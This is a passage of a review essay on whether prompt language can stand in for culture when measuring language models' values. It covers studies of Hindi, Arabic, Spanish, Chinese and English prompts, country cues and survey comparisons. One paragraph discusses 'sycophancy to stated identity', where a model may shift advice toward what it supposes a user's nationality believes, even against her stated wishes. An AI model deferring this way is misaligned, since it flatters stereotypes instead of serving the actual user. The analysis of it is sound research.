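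A bigger worry is that the judges may score the same advice differently in different languages. They presumably compared Hindi or Korean replies with English ones, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575 overall. If both scored all non-English advice 0.14 points too high, the corrected effects would be about −0.28 for Claude and zero for Gemini. The 0.28-point gap between the models would remain, because the error affects both equally. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that the models move in opposite directions.

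The p-values for the language effects are also less convincing after correcting for the number of tests. With three models, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. Gemini's p-value of 0.034 is well above that, and Claude's 0.017 is just above it. Jeripity Venkata applied this correction to his claim that all three models favor individualism, but not to the language effects. He also reports no direct test of the difference between Claude and Gemini. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests a difference of about three standard errors, which would still be significant after the correction. But this calculation treats the 90 pairs as independent, although they repeat the same ten dilemmas across countries.

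The effect of prompt language on GPT-5.4 (+0.094) is not statistically significant, but it is close to the effect on Gemini (+0.139), and the study is too small to tell the two apart. The result therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 ignores language, as the paper says.

Averaging over models also hides large differences between languages. Without a stated country, Hindi lowered the score by 1.08 points from the English baseline, and Spanish by 0.18. With India or Mexico stated, the effects shrank to −0.12 for Hindi and +0.02 for Spanish. These results are consistent with the models assuming an Indian user when prompted in Hindi, while a Spanish prompt could have come from some twenty countries. But Japanese, which is tied even more closely to one country, lowered the score by only 0.33, so assumed nationality can't fully explain the differences. Google Translate produced all the translations,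 and formal Hindi may sound more deferential than casual English, according to the paper.

The study's comparison with human values is its weakest part. It reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers in the same countries. But its table of survey values lists Japan at 5, the top of the scale, on the item about religion, and China at 1 on the item about authority. The paper says these scores mark the ends of each question's own answer scale, but a national average could reach an end only if practically everyone gave the same extreme answer. The 0.76 figure is therefore doubtful. This doesn't affect the language effects, which were measured by comparing replies with each other.

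### American and Chinese models, and images

Once the prompt named the country, the local language lost most of its benefit in the data from Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, and in a smaller study of Chinese and American models it moved answers further from China's published scores. In that smaller study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI, including GPT-5. They prompted each model in English and Simplified Chinese, with no cue, an American cue or a Chinese cue. Each model answered Hofstede's 24 questions twenty times in each of the six conditions. The table shows the average distance from China's published scores, in points per dimension.

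| | English | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| China cue | 26.3 | 29.4 |

Without a country cue, prompting in Chinese brought the answers 5.7 points closer to China than prompting in English did, but with the cue it left them 3.1 points further away. The cue was far more effective in English than in Chinese. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, so a model developed in China doesn't necessarily have a Chinese profile.

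These distances are uncertain because the constants behind Hofstede's national scores are unreported, so Luther and Brown chose their own to fit the models' scores into a range of 0 to 100. Different constants would change every distance in the table and could change which country a model seems closest to. Luther and Brown also asked how "the average person" feels, which invites a prediction about other people even when the prompt has no cue.

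In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) crossed prompt language with the developer's country instead of a stated one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 eight psychological tasks in English and Chinese, using each company's image generator for drawing tasks. They ran each combination 100 times. Testing both models in both languages avoids the problem with Negru and colleagues' comparison, in which developer and language changed together.

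The tasks came from studies in which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ. For instance, Japanese participants mention more background objects than Americans when they describe a scene, but the models mentioned more in English than in Chinese. Of the 18 human patterns in the paper's summary table, the difference between prompt languages matched eight and the difference between developers matched seven. For example, Chinese prompts moved the models' ratings of collective causes for a colleague's lateness closer to those of East Asians. No one could have predicted from the human studies which language effects would match.

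The study includes only one company from each country, so its comparison of developers' countries is a comparison of OpenAI with Baidu. Differences between the two could come from their training methods, data choices or model sizes. Conclusions about national origin would require testing at least several developers in each country.

Models can also convey values without answering questions. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in image generators, using prompts that describe a situation but leave its values open. For example, a picture of a teacher and students talking could show the teacher lecturing or listening closely to a child. The team combined English, Chinese, Hindi and Thai with instructions such as "Set the scene in China", making 14 conditions. Other AI models then judged which of two opposing values each image supported, and they agreed with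 human reviewers about 83% of the time on a sample.

All six image systems leaned toward equality over hierarchy, individual autonomy over group duty, and enjoyment over restraint. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese reversed none of these leanings. Changing the setting from the United States to China had a larger effect, but mostly on the strength of the leanings. Counting a leaning as preserved unless it reverses is a generous standard, because one that weakened from 90% of images to 55% would still count. Half of the systems ran with a feature that rewrites or expands the user's prompt before the image is generated. If that feature turns English and Chinese prompts into similar wording, the original language may barely affect the image.

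### What the name of a country adds

A stated country is easier to interpret than a prompt language in one respect, because it identifies whom the researcher has in mind. But its effect isn't a pure measure of culture either, because it depends on what the model associates with the country's name and on the prompt's instructions for using that name.

The cruder national associations are easy to spot in a model's written replies. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini to answer as a Dutch person and describe an ideal job, its reply described organizing bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields, with stops for craft beer. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Replies like these can still end in a plausible rating, and most evaluations keep only the rating.

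The scores may also show subtler stereotypes. When English prompts asked for an Arab perspective, the model's answers correlated with Egyptian answers at 0.48, but with Iranian ones at 0.67, Turkish ones at 0.62 and Indian ones at 0.57. When the prompts asked for an Indian perspective, the correlation with Indian answers was only 0.20. The word "Arab" seems to have produced a generally traditional and religious profile that fits several countries, most of them not Arab. Egypt's lower figure calls for some caution because the survey there omitted four questions on sexual morality, including homosexuality and sex before marriage. That omission can't explain why the Arab profile fit Indian answers so much better than the Indian profile did.

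On Hofstede's scale of individualism, adjusted so that 0 is the midpoint, the models scored as follows in English and Chinese:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective of a human | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Perspective of a Chinese person | −0.03 | 0.06 |

Models made the imagined Chinese person more collectivist when prompted in English than when prompted in Chinese. The same was true of the other nine countries outside the United States, even Germany. This could be because models learn about other cultures largely from English texts and so describe them from outside, a suggestion by Kharchenko and colleagues that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite. But the same pattern would also appear if models followed the instruction to imagine someone from a given country less closely in languages other than English, and stayed nearer to their individualist default.

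A stereotype can score well on these tests, because answers that doubled every real difference between nations would still have a correlation of 1. Hofstede's country scores appear in many English-language textbooks and websites, so a model told to be Japanese may partly be reproducing Japan's published score. That is a guess, but it would help explain why the cue's advantage in English was so much larger on Hofstede's dimensions than on the WVS.

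Stereotypes also understate how much people within a country differ. In the same study, about 87% of the twelve replies to an English prompt with a country cue matched the most common reply. Real Indians disagree about divorce and hierarchy far more than that. Twelve runs of one prompt aren't meant to represent a population, but an evaluator who compares only averages won't notice that the replies vary so little, as if they came from a single typical Indian.

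The wording of the cue also matters. "Reply from the perspective of an Indian person" is an instruction to predict or impersonate someone. "I am from India" describes the person who will read the answer, and "Set the scene in India" describes the content of a picture. A model could answer well from an Indian person's perspective without changing the advice it gives Indian users.

A model told "I am from India" may also change its answer out of deference. Jeripity Venkata calls it "sycophancy to stated identity" when a model adapts to the nationality that users claim, whatever language they write in. Sycophancy means telling people what they would like to hear, and the word may be too harsh for some of these changes. Leaving a marriage, for example, can have different legal and financial consequences in India and Germany, and good advice should reflect that. But the word fits some cases. In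 one of his dilemmas, a woman says she does not want to give up her career, although her husband and both families expect her to. If the model urges her to compromise more strongly once she mentions India, it may be deferring to what it supposes Indians believe, even though she has just said that she disagrees.

To separate these explanations, evaluators could present the same dilemma as coming from an Indian user and from a German user asking on behalf of an Indian friend. If the advice changes only when the user is Indian, deference is the more likely cause. If it changes equally in both versions, the model is applying something it has learned about life in India, whether or not it is accurate.

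## Arabic and Spanish, each compared with several countries

Most users never name their country, and a prompt in Arabic or Spanish could have come from any of about twenty.

Linguists call a language pluricentric when it has several national standard varieties. Newspapers in Madrid and Mexico City both print standard Spanish, but they differ in some vocabulary and grammar. The verb for "to stand up" is *levantarse* in Spain and usually *pararse* in Latin America, and an Argentine addresses a friend as *vos* rather than *tú*.

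Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news, official documents and formal education, is much the same from Morocco to Iraq, but hardly anyone learns it as a first language. At home people speak a regional variety, and speakers from distant regions can struggle to understand each other. Saudi Arabia alone has several such varieties, including Najdi and Hijazi, as Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues point out in *Beyond Fluency* (2026). A question in Modern Standard Arabic therefore gives almost no clue to where its writer lives, whereas a single word in a Spanish question can show which side of the Atlantic it comes from.

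### One answer and five reference populations

Suppose 20% of people in Egypt, 30% in Jordan and 60% in Morocco approve of something, and a model approves in 40% of its replies to the Arabic question. The table compares the model with each country and with two averages, using rounded populations of 115 million for Egypt, 12 million for Jordan and 38 million for Morocco.

| Reference population | Approval | Distance from the model's 40% | Alignment score |
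|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20% | 20 points | 0.80 |
| Jordan | 30% | 10 points | 0.90 |
| Morocco | 60% | 20 points | 0.80 |
| Mean of the three, equal weights | 37% | 3 points | 0.97 |
| Mean of the three, weighted by population | 30% | 10 points | 0.90 |

The model is more approving than Egyptians and less approving than Moroccans by the same amount. It scores best against the equal-weight mean of 37%, although none of the three countries has that figure. Weighting by population lowers the score because Egyptians make up 70% of the combined population.

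The right average depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The equal-weight mean describes the average country, while the population-weighted mean describes the average person. An evaluator who cares about what most Arabic speakers encounter needs the population-weighted mean, but Jordanians make up only 7% of it, so a model could be badly wrong about Jordan with hardly any effect on the score.

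The choice of country can reverse a finding about language. If the same model approved in 50% of its English replies, switching to Arabic would move it ten points closer to Egypt, Jordan and both averages, but ten points further from Morocco. A researcher who used Egypt would report that Arabic improves cultural alignment, while one who used Morocco would report that Arabic reduces it.

### Everyone interviewed in Arabic

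Wedgwood and colleagues did not pick one country to stand for Arabic or Spanish. Their 13 samples include Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish. Three more are English-speaking countries, and French, Hindi, Russian and Chinese have one country each. The researchers put each WVS question to their four models in four ways:

- in the local language, with no country named
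- with a statement about the user, such as "I am from Jordan"
- with an instruction to answer as if from Jordan
- with a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer

For the language-only prompts, the reference population is everyone interviewed in that language, pooled across countries. Shift magnitude is the paper's term for the distance between a model's new answer and its answer to the plain English question. Directional alignment is the gain in cultural alignment over that English answer.

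If a model answers "no" in English and "yes" in Arabic to the invented question above, the shift is 1, the maximum. For Egypt, where 20% say yes, the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so directional alignment is −0.6. It is −0.4 for Jordan and +0.2 for Morocco. If the three countries have equal weight, the pool's score is −0.27, the average of the three countries' scores.

When a model gives a single answer to each question, as here, its distance from a pool always equals the weighted average of its distances from the countries in that pool. (A model that divides its replies 40 to 60, like the one in the table, can be closer to the pool than to any country.) A pooled score near zero could therefore mean that Arabic made little difference to the match with any country, or that it improved the match with some countries and worsened it with others.

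The weights in the pool matter for the same reason. Wedgwood and colleagues use the WVS's respondent weights and mention no adjustment for the size of countries. The WVS interviewed about 1,200 people in each of Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, so without such an adjustment Jordan gets roughly ten times as much weight per resident as Egypt. The pooled reference is then close to an average that counts each country equally. Taken literally, the pool also includes everyone interviewed in Arabic in Iraq, Lebanon, Libya and Tunisia, which the study doesn't test separately.

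### Language alone against prediction

The table shows directional alignment for all four kinds of prompt. Coverage is the share of questions for which the model gave a usable answer.

| Model | Language only | "I am from" | "Answer as if from" | Prediction | Coverage, language only | Coverage, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 99.7% | 96.7% |
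| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 99.1% | 96.3% |

Asking for a prediction about a named country moved all four models' answers closer to the reference population's, and always by more than changing the language alone did. The two columns use different reference populations, pooled speakers in one and single countries in the other, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the English answers were about equally far from both (0.337 and 0.343 for GPT-5.4).

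In the language-only condition, English prompts have zero shift and zero directional alignment by definition, because the English answer is the baseline. The paper doesn't state whether these zeros enter the language-only averages, but its total of 21,008 replies includes a language-only reply for all 13 samples, three of them English. If the averages cover all 13, the figures for the other ten are 30% further from zero. Directional alignment would then be about −0.007 for GPT-5.4, −0.013 for Claude, 0.016 for Gemini and −0.044 for Qwen. Prediction would still do better in every model.

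The correction matters more for shift magnitude. Wedgwood and colleagues report that prompts naming a country generally move the answers more than language alone does. For Gemini, the average shift was 0.128 with language alone and 0.168 with "I am from". Without the English zeros, the language-only average would be 0.166, almost the same as the "I am from" average. The "I am from" average would probably change too if it covered only the ten non-English samples, so we can't tell from the published averages how much that sentence adds.

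All the prompts that named a country were in the local language. The scores for Jordan therefore come from prompts that both used Arabic and named the country. The study had no English prompts about Jordan for comparison, so it can't show whether using Arabic affected the scores.

### Results by country and missing answers

Jordan had the highest directional alignment of the 13 samples in predictions by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had consistently high alignment. Averaged over the three Arabic-speaking countries, the gain from prediction was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. Great Britain, Canada and the United States had the smallest gains.

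The score measures improvement over the English answer, and British opinion leaves less room for improvement, so this ranking doesn't mean that the models understood Jordanians better than Britons. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models have a coarse but useful picture of countries whose people are more religious and more traditional than English speakers in rich countries. That picture is less accurate on finer distinctions. GPT-5.4 placed Moroccans below the world average in optimism about science and technology, although they are slightly above it. It also placed Argentines and Colombians above the average, when they are below it.

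Jais, an Arabic-centered model with eight billion parameters, did no better, with an average directional alignment of −0.022 when it predicted answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Jais is probably much smaller than the commercial models, so this result is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training. It does show that fluency in Arabic doesn't guarantee that a model will accurately predict what people in these countries think.

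Missing answers complicate comparisons between Arabic and Spanish. Claude's refusals were concentrated in Arabic, and many of Gemini's were in Arabic too. Gemini has the highest prediction score in the table, 0.075, but it answered only 79% of the questions. If the unanswered questions had brought no gain, Gemini's score would be 0.059 and GPT-5.4's would be 0.071. That assumption is arbitrary, because the unanswered questions could as easily have been the ones where a correct guess would have gained the most. A fairer test would score only the questions that every model answered in every language, and list the questions it excluded.

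### One Arab culture or several

Pooling Arabic speakers is easier to defend if they share a culture. Keleg argues that researchers too often assume they do when building and testing Arabic models. He cites a multiple-choice question about men's clothing suitable for a family gathering. The options include a formal shirt and trousers, but the only answer marked correct is a *jellabiya* and *ghutra*, a long robe and a headscarf. Another question is about how the speaker ate *kabsa*, a rice dish, and the answer key accepts "my hand" but not "a spoon". These answers fit some Gulf countries but not other parts of the Arab world.

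The benchmark with the statement about men and women in cafés also counts it as true that Arabs consider Islam integral to their cultural identity. Many Arabs do, but Egypt and Lebanon have large Christian minorities, and not every Muslim sees religion this way. Keleg notes that writing "most Arabs" would make the statement more accurate. He describes the clothing and food questions as cherry-picked, so they show that such errors occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

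The opposing view has a long history. Arab nationalists in the twentieth century wanted to unite the Arab countries, and Islam, the majority religion, discourages tribal divisions. Many people across the region also share a literary language and much of their media, so they have more in common than people from a random set of countries would. At the other extreme, some people emphasize national identities that go back to ancient Egypt, Babylon or the Amazigh peoples of North Africa, and may avoid calling themselves Arab. The disagreement also appears in Wikipedia, where, according to Keleg, the Modern Standard Arabic article on Arabs leans toward the unified view, while the Egyptian Arabic one leaves Egypt out.

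Keleg accepts that Arabs share many norms and values, but he is arguing about how to build models and does not survey people. Survey data can test how far opinions differ. For their MENAValues benchmark, Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, collected 864 questions with human answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 291 came from the WVS and 573 from the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of 14 Arab countries. They compared the distributions of answers for pairs of countries and found similarity scores above 0.95. They concluded that the region shares a way of expressing opinions, despite real disagreement on particular issues.

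This supports the shared-culture view less than it seems. The scores are based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays small even for differences most people would consider large. If similarity is 1 minus the divergence, two countries with approval rates of 30% and 55% still score 0.95. The WVS part of the data also includes Iran and Turkey, so high scores throughout the region would not show that Arabic speakers differ from their neighbors. Comparing each country with one outside the region, such as Germany, would show whether 0.95 is unusually high.

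### Arabic answers that lose the differences between countries

Zahraei and Asgari asked seven models the 864 questions in English and in each country's main language, which was Persian for Iran, Turkish for Turkey and Arabic for the other 14. Native speakers checked the translations. Some prompts named no country, some told the model to imagine being an average person from a given country, such as Egypt, and others asked how such a person would respond.

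Their measure of consistency between languages is 100% when a model gives the same answers in both, and falls as the answers get further apart on the scale. They calculated a similar score for the two ways of naming a nationality, imagining the person and describing the person. This score is a rough point of comparison for the effect of language.

| Model | Consistency between English and local language | Consistency between the two ways of naming a nationality |
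|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Fanar | 83.1% | 91.4% |
| Aya Expanse | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| ALLaM | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 88.5% |

For Mistral, changing the language had a far larger effect than changing the instruction. For GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Aya, the two changes had about the same effect. Fanar and ALLaM, which were built for Arabic, were less consistent between languages than GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and they matched human answers in the region no better than the general models did. Prompt details can also affect consistency. Fanar's fell to 67.1% when Zahraei and Asgari asked for brief reasoning before the answer.

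Their most relevant result for the language proxy comes from principal component analysis, which reduces many answers to a few dimensions so that similar sets of answers lie close together. In English, the models gave different answers for different countries. In the local languages, answers for the Arabic-speaking countries clustered together, while those for Iran and Turkey stood apart. Zahraei and Asgari conclude that multilingual training may lead models to treat language as a perfect proxy for culture. If so, the models share the mistake of evaluators who use prompt language to represent a culture.

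The clustering also has more ordinary explanations. Prompts that name no country are identical for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries, so the answers must be the same. When the prompt names a nationality, the Arabic questions still share a translation. If that translation makes one option sound more attractive, it shifts the answers for Egypt, Qatar and Morocco in the same direction and separates them from Iran's. Real differences between the three could remain but look small on a plot dominated by the gaps between languages. An evaluator could check this by subtracting the average Arabic answer to each question and measuring how far apart the 14 countries remain, compared with English.

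Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found a similar loss of contrast within Arabic and traced much of it to the questions. They tested JEV, a model that assigns a probability to each answer option and doesn't generate text. It answered Hofstede's 24 questions for matched Saudi and American personas, and without a persona. The gap between the two personas was 87% as large as the gap between Hofstede's published scores in English and 62% as large in Arabic, measured along the direction of the published gap. The researchers also paired persona descriptions in one language with questions in the other, and found that Arabic questions lowered the percentage by about 30 points and Arabic descriptions by about 4. Because they used a single official translation, they couldn't tell whether Arabic itself or the translation's wording caused the drop.

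Prompting in Arabic without a persona did not reliably make the answers more Saudi. In Asseri and Asseri's main prompt format, switching from English to Arabic moved only one of the six dimensions in the Saudi direction. In the other seven formats it moved three or four, which is about what chance would produce. Asseri and Asseri caution against using a prompt language to represent a country.

Even a single Arab country has two possible sets of reference scores. Hofstede's scores put Saudi Arabia at 25 for individualism and 52 for indulgence. Almutairi, Heller and Yen, who argue that Arab states differ more than researchers assume, put it at 48 and 14 in a 2021 study. JEV's English answers covered 104% of the difference when measured against the 2021 scores, compared with 87% against Hofstede's.

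### Seven varieties of Spanish

Spanish allows a test that Modern Standard Arabic doesn't, because standard written Spanish differs between countries. *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 multiple-choice questions written for the study, 20 on grammar and ten on vocabulary. Each model was told which region it came from and asked to choose the most natural option. For example, a model told it is from Mexico or Central America should choose *vístete y córrele* ("get dressed and run") over *vístete y corre*, which is right for the other six varieties.

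| Variety | GPT-4o, correct out of 30 | Mean of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Peninsular (Spain) | 29 | 22.7 |
| Chilean | 24 | 16.6 |
| Rioplatense (around the River Plate) | 28 | 15.9 |
| Continental Caribbean | 22 | 15.4 |
| Mexican and Central American | 21 | 14.8 |
| Andean | 21 | 13.7 |
| Antillean | 21 | 13.6 |

The nine-model means come from adding up the published results. Every model scored highest on Peninsular Spanish, and the lead was clear for all but GPT-4o, which scored only one question higher on it than on Rioplatense. The variety spoken in Mexico and Central America scored low despite having the most speakers, so the number of speakers is evidently a poor guide to how well a model knows a variety. The amount of text looks like a better one. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a variety's average score and the number of words from its countries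 in a large collection of Spanish web text. However, there are only seven varieties, and Peninsular Spanish's much higher score may account for much of the correlation.

A model could also score high on Peninsular Spanish without recognizing regional varieties well. If it ignored the stated region and always chose the form used in Spain, it would get all 30 Peninsular questions right, along with any questions where another variety uses the same form. Its results would resemble those of several weaker models in the study. Some questions have only two options, so a score near 15 may be little better than guessing. One could separate recognition from a Peninsular default by counting how often a model changes its answer when a change in the stated region changes the correct answer.

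Testing a model's knowledge of regional vocabulary and grammar does not measure its values. A model can know that Venezuelans call beans *caraotas* and still give every Spanish speaker the same advice about divorce. It can also fail the vocabulary test but answer differently when a user writes *vos*, because it associates that word with Argentina. If a model defaults to Peninsular grammar, it is reasonable to suspect that its answers to Spanish prompts without regional markers lean toward opinion in Spain, but the test provides no evidence that they do. An evaluator would have to compare the model's answers to value questions with surveys from Spain and several Latin American countries.

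### Dialect as a finer proxy

Evaluators could try to improve the language proxy by writing value questions in a regional variety, such as Rioplatense Spanish or Egyptian Arabic, which is associated with fewer countries than Spanish or Arabic as a whole. *NileChat* (2025), a project on models for local communities, did something like this for Egypt and Morocco. It adapted WVS questions into multiple-choice items in the local language and scored the models against the distribution of survey answers. This is better than comparing one Arabic answer with both countries, because the model can answer differently for each country.

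Regional varieties don't match national borders. The Mexican and Central American variety in the Spanish test covers seven countries, from Mexico to Panama, whose people may not agree with one another any more than Spanish speakers elsewhere do. Hijazi, by contrast, is spoken in only part of Saudi Arabia. To compare answers in Hijazi with its speakers' views, an evaluator would need survey results by region or home dialect rather than a national average.

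Models may also misunderstand the question. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, who work for a data company, wrote 31 prompts in Saudi dialect and had people score the replies of four models from 2026. One prompt uses an expression that literally asks God to whiten someone's face but conveys thanks and respect. Another uses a word that looks like "blue" to mean dashing to the shop. Replies gained points for meeting the criteria for a correct answer and lost points for each error. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%.

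The benchmark makes models look worse than they would in ordinary conversation, because each prompt was tried on a model beforehand and revised or dropped if the model answered it perfectly. With 31 prompts, differences between the top three models mean little. Still, the kinds of errors it found would spoil a value survey. Fabrication made up 11.2% of them, and misleading or unclear framing, which includes the wrong level of formality, made up 37.3%. If a model misses the tone of a question about obeying one's parents, its answer may change for reasons unrelated to Saudi values.

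People have trouble with unfamiliar dialects too. Keleg cites studies in which Arabic speakers were harsher when judging whether posts were hate speech, and worse at spotting sarcasm, if the posts were in a dialect they didn't speak. An evaluation in Moroccan Arabic therefore needs Moroccan reviewers rather than, for example, native Arabic speakers from Kuwait.

Translating survey questions into dialect also carries the usual risks of translation. Putting a formal question about confidence in parliament into the language of family conversation changes its tone, and WVS respondents may never have heard it in those words. If a model gives more traditional answers in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the informal style could be the reason. People also do not necessarily use dialect with a chatbot. Keleg points out that the same Arabic speaker may prefer Standard Arabic, a local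 variety, English or French in different situations, and that researchers do not yet know when people choose each one. An evaluation in Moroccan Arabic would not show how a model answers a Moroccan who asks for career advice in French.

Researchers can best use dialect by treating it as a clue about the user and measuring how it affects a model's answers. They could ask the same value questions in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian Arabic, each with no country stated, with "I am from Egypt" and with "I am from Morocco". They could also add factual questions in the same style to check comprehension. If Egyptian Arabic changed the answers even when the user claimed to be Moroccan, the cause would have to be something other than a guess about where the user lives.

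## English as a world language, and countries with several languages

A question in English is even weaker evidence of its writer's country than a question in Arabic. The writer may be a native speaker in Ireland, Australia or the United States. In Nigeria, Kenya, India and Singapore, English is an official language that many people learn at school and use at work while speaking another language at home. Many people in other countries, such as Brazil and Sweden, learn it as a foreign language. Worldwide, people who speak English as an additional language outnumber native speakers. Spelling helps only a little. A writer who puts a *u* in "colour" is probably not American but could be British, Kenyan or Indian, and a Swede might use either spelling.

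Evaluators have nonetheless treated English both as the language of the United States and as the baseline for measuring every other language's effect, and these roles conflict. Jeripity Venkata's "American baseline" has both. Such a baseline is useful but not neutral. If a model's responses to English prompts always reflect American assumptions, switching from English to Hindi combines a move away from those assumptions with a move toward Indian ones, and the evaluator sees only the combined effect.

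In Jeripity Venkata's study, adding "I am from Nigeria" to the English dilemmas made the models' advice less individualist, so their default answers were evidently not tailored to a Nigerian user. An evaluator could estimate which country's users the default answers are tailored to by asking the same English questions with no country cue and then with cues for the United States, Britain, Nigeria, India and Singapore. The country whose cue changes the answers least is the best guess.

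### People from 75 countries, all writing in English

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people from many countries want from a model when they all use English. The study recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, from an online platform for paid research. In November and December 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

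Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model on a slider, recorded from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about facts, fluency and helpfulness, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed far more about alignment with values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Since these ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of participants must have chosen below 28 or above 80.

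The language of the questionnaire can't explain this spread, because everyone read the same English text. Nationality may not explain much of it either, since the figure includes disagreement among people from the same country. PRISM also has too few participants from most countries to compare them individually. The American and British samples had to include at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the 33 other countries where the researchers recruited separately, or about 27 per country. The slider also measured what people want from a model rather than what they think about divorce or religion.

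Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. They then grouped the opening messages by meaning into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the messages. Some groups of people raised certain topics more often than others did, but every topic included messages from people of varied backgrounds. A model therefore can't reliably work out where an English speaker lives from the subject of their question.

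PRISM's participants are not representative of their countries' populations. They all speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans toward white, Western and educated people. A Mexican participant can't represent Mexicans in general, but might be reasonably representative of Mexicans who write to chatbots in English. No national survey provides a reference population for that group.

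### Hindi for India and French for Canada

The reverse problem arises when a country has several languages and the evaluator picks one. Studies that include India usually pair it with Hindi. The 2011 census recorded Hindi as the mother tongue of about 44% of Indians, counting Bhojpuri and many other varieties as Hindi. Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil each have tens of millions of speakers. A lawyer in Chennai would be more likely to write to a chatbot in English or Tamil than in Hindi.

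Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the Hindi answers with the average for all Indians, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues used only Indians interviewed in Hindi. These two methods can give different results. Suppose that 30% of Hindi speakers approve of something and 50% of other Indians do. Hindi speakers are 44% of the population, so national approval is 41%. If 30% of a model's Hindi replies express approval, the model matches Hindi speakers perfectly, but its alignment score against the national average is only 0.89. If 41% do, it gets a perfect national score, even though its approval rate is about 11 points too high for Hindi speakers and 9 points too low for everyone else.

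Comparing Hindi answers with Hindi speakers is the better choice, as long as the evaluator doesn't call the result "India". The same caution applies to French in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, where the sample labeled Canada consists of people interviewed in French. French interviews made up about 23% of the Canadian interviews in the surveys that Vicario and colleagues used, and French-speaking Canadians live mostly in Quebec. A finding about this sample doesn't cover Toronto or Vancouver, or most of the world's French speakers, who live in France, Africa, Belgium and Switzerland.

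#### Using the interview language

The interview language also lets an evaluator compare language groups within a country instead of choosing one. For Canada, this would mean splitting the respondents into a French group and an English group, then asking a model the same questions in both languages with "I am from Canada" in every prompt. If the prompt language brings out the views of the matching group, French answers should be closer to the French group and English answers closer to the English group. One number captures this:

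G = [A(French, French group) − A(French, English group)] − [A(English, French group) − A(English, English group)]

A is the alignment score, whose first argument is the prompt language and whose second is the reference population. In an invented example, the French answers score 0.84 against the French group and 0.80 against the English group, and the English answers score 0.82 and 0.81 respectively. G is then 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Subtracting the second bracket removes the 0.01 by which the model matches the French group better even in English, since writing in French doesn't cause that difference.

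Small groups would limit what such a study could detect. In a national sample of 1,200 people, a group making up 23% has 276 members. If opinion on a question is about evenly divided, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so gaps of less than about seven points could be due to chance.

The interview language also doesn't exactly match a person's community. Bilingual people may choose either version, and many immigrants to Canada answer in English without having grown up with it. Harzing's students came from the same population and were assigned a version at random, yet they answered differently in English. Part of any gap between the Canadian groups could therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the people. An evaluator could estimate that part by randomly assigning bilingual Canadians to the French or English version.

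### Language groups in African countries

Africa is a demanding place to test whether nations or language groups are the better unit, because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for either. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, proposed a test that others have since adapted. They divided countries into administrative regions, averaged the WVS answers in each region, and used a computer to group the regions with the most similar averages. If national culture is a meaningful concept, regions of the same country should fall in the same group.

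van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, reports that in the analysis of 299 regions in 28 countries, 58 of the 64 African regions grouped with the others from their country. But he doubts that regions are the right unit. If two ethnic groups live in equal numbers in each of two regions, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups disagree. So he repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, using 2014 and 2015 data from the Afrobarometer, a survey of attitudes in 35 African countries. He identified most groups by the ethnic community people said they belonged to and some by home language, and he required at least 50 respondents in each group.

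In the 26 countries south of the Sahara with more than one group, 126 of 187 groups, or 67%, clustered with other groups from their own country. The table shows how much the countries differed.

| Country | Ethnolinguistic groups | Most groups in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 9 | 9 |
| South Africa | 13 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 6 | 4 |
| Kenya | 11 | 5 |
| Uganda | 14 | 3 |
| Zambia | 4 | 1 |

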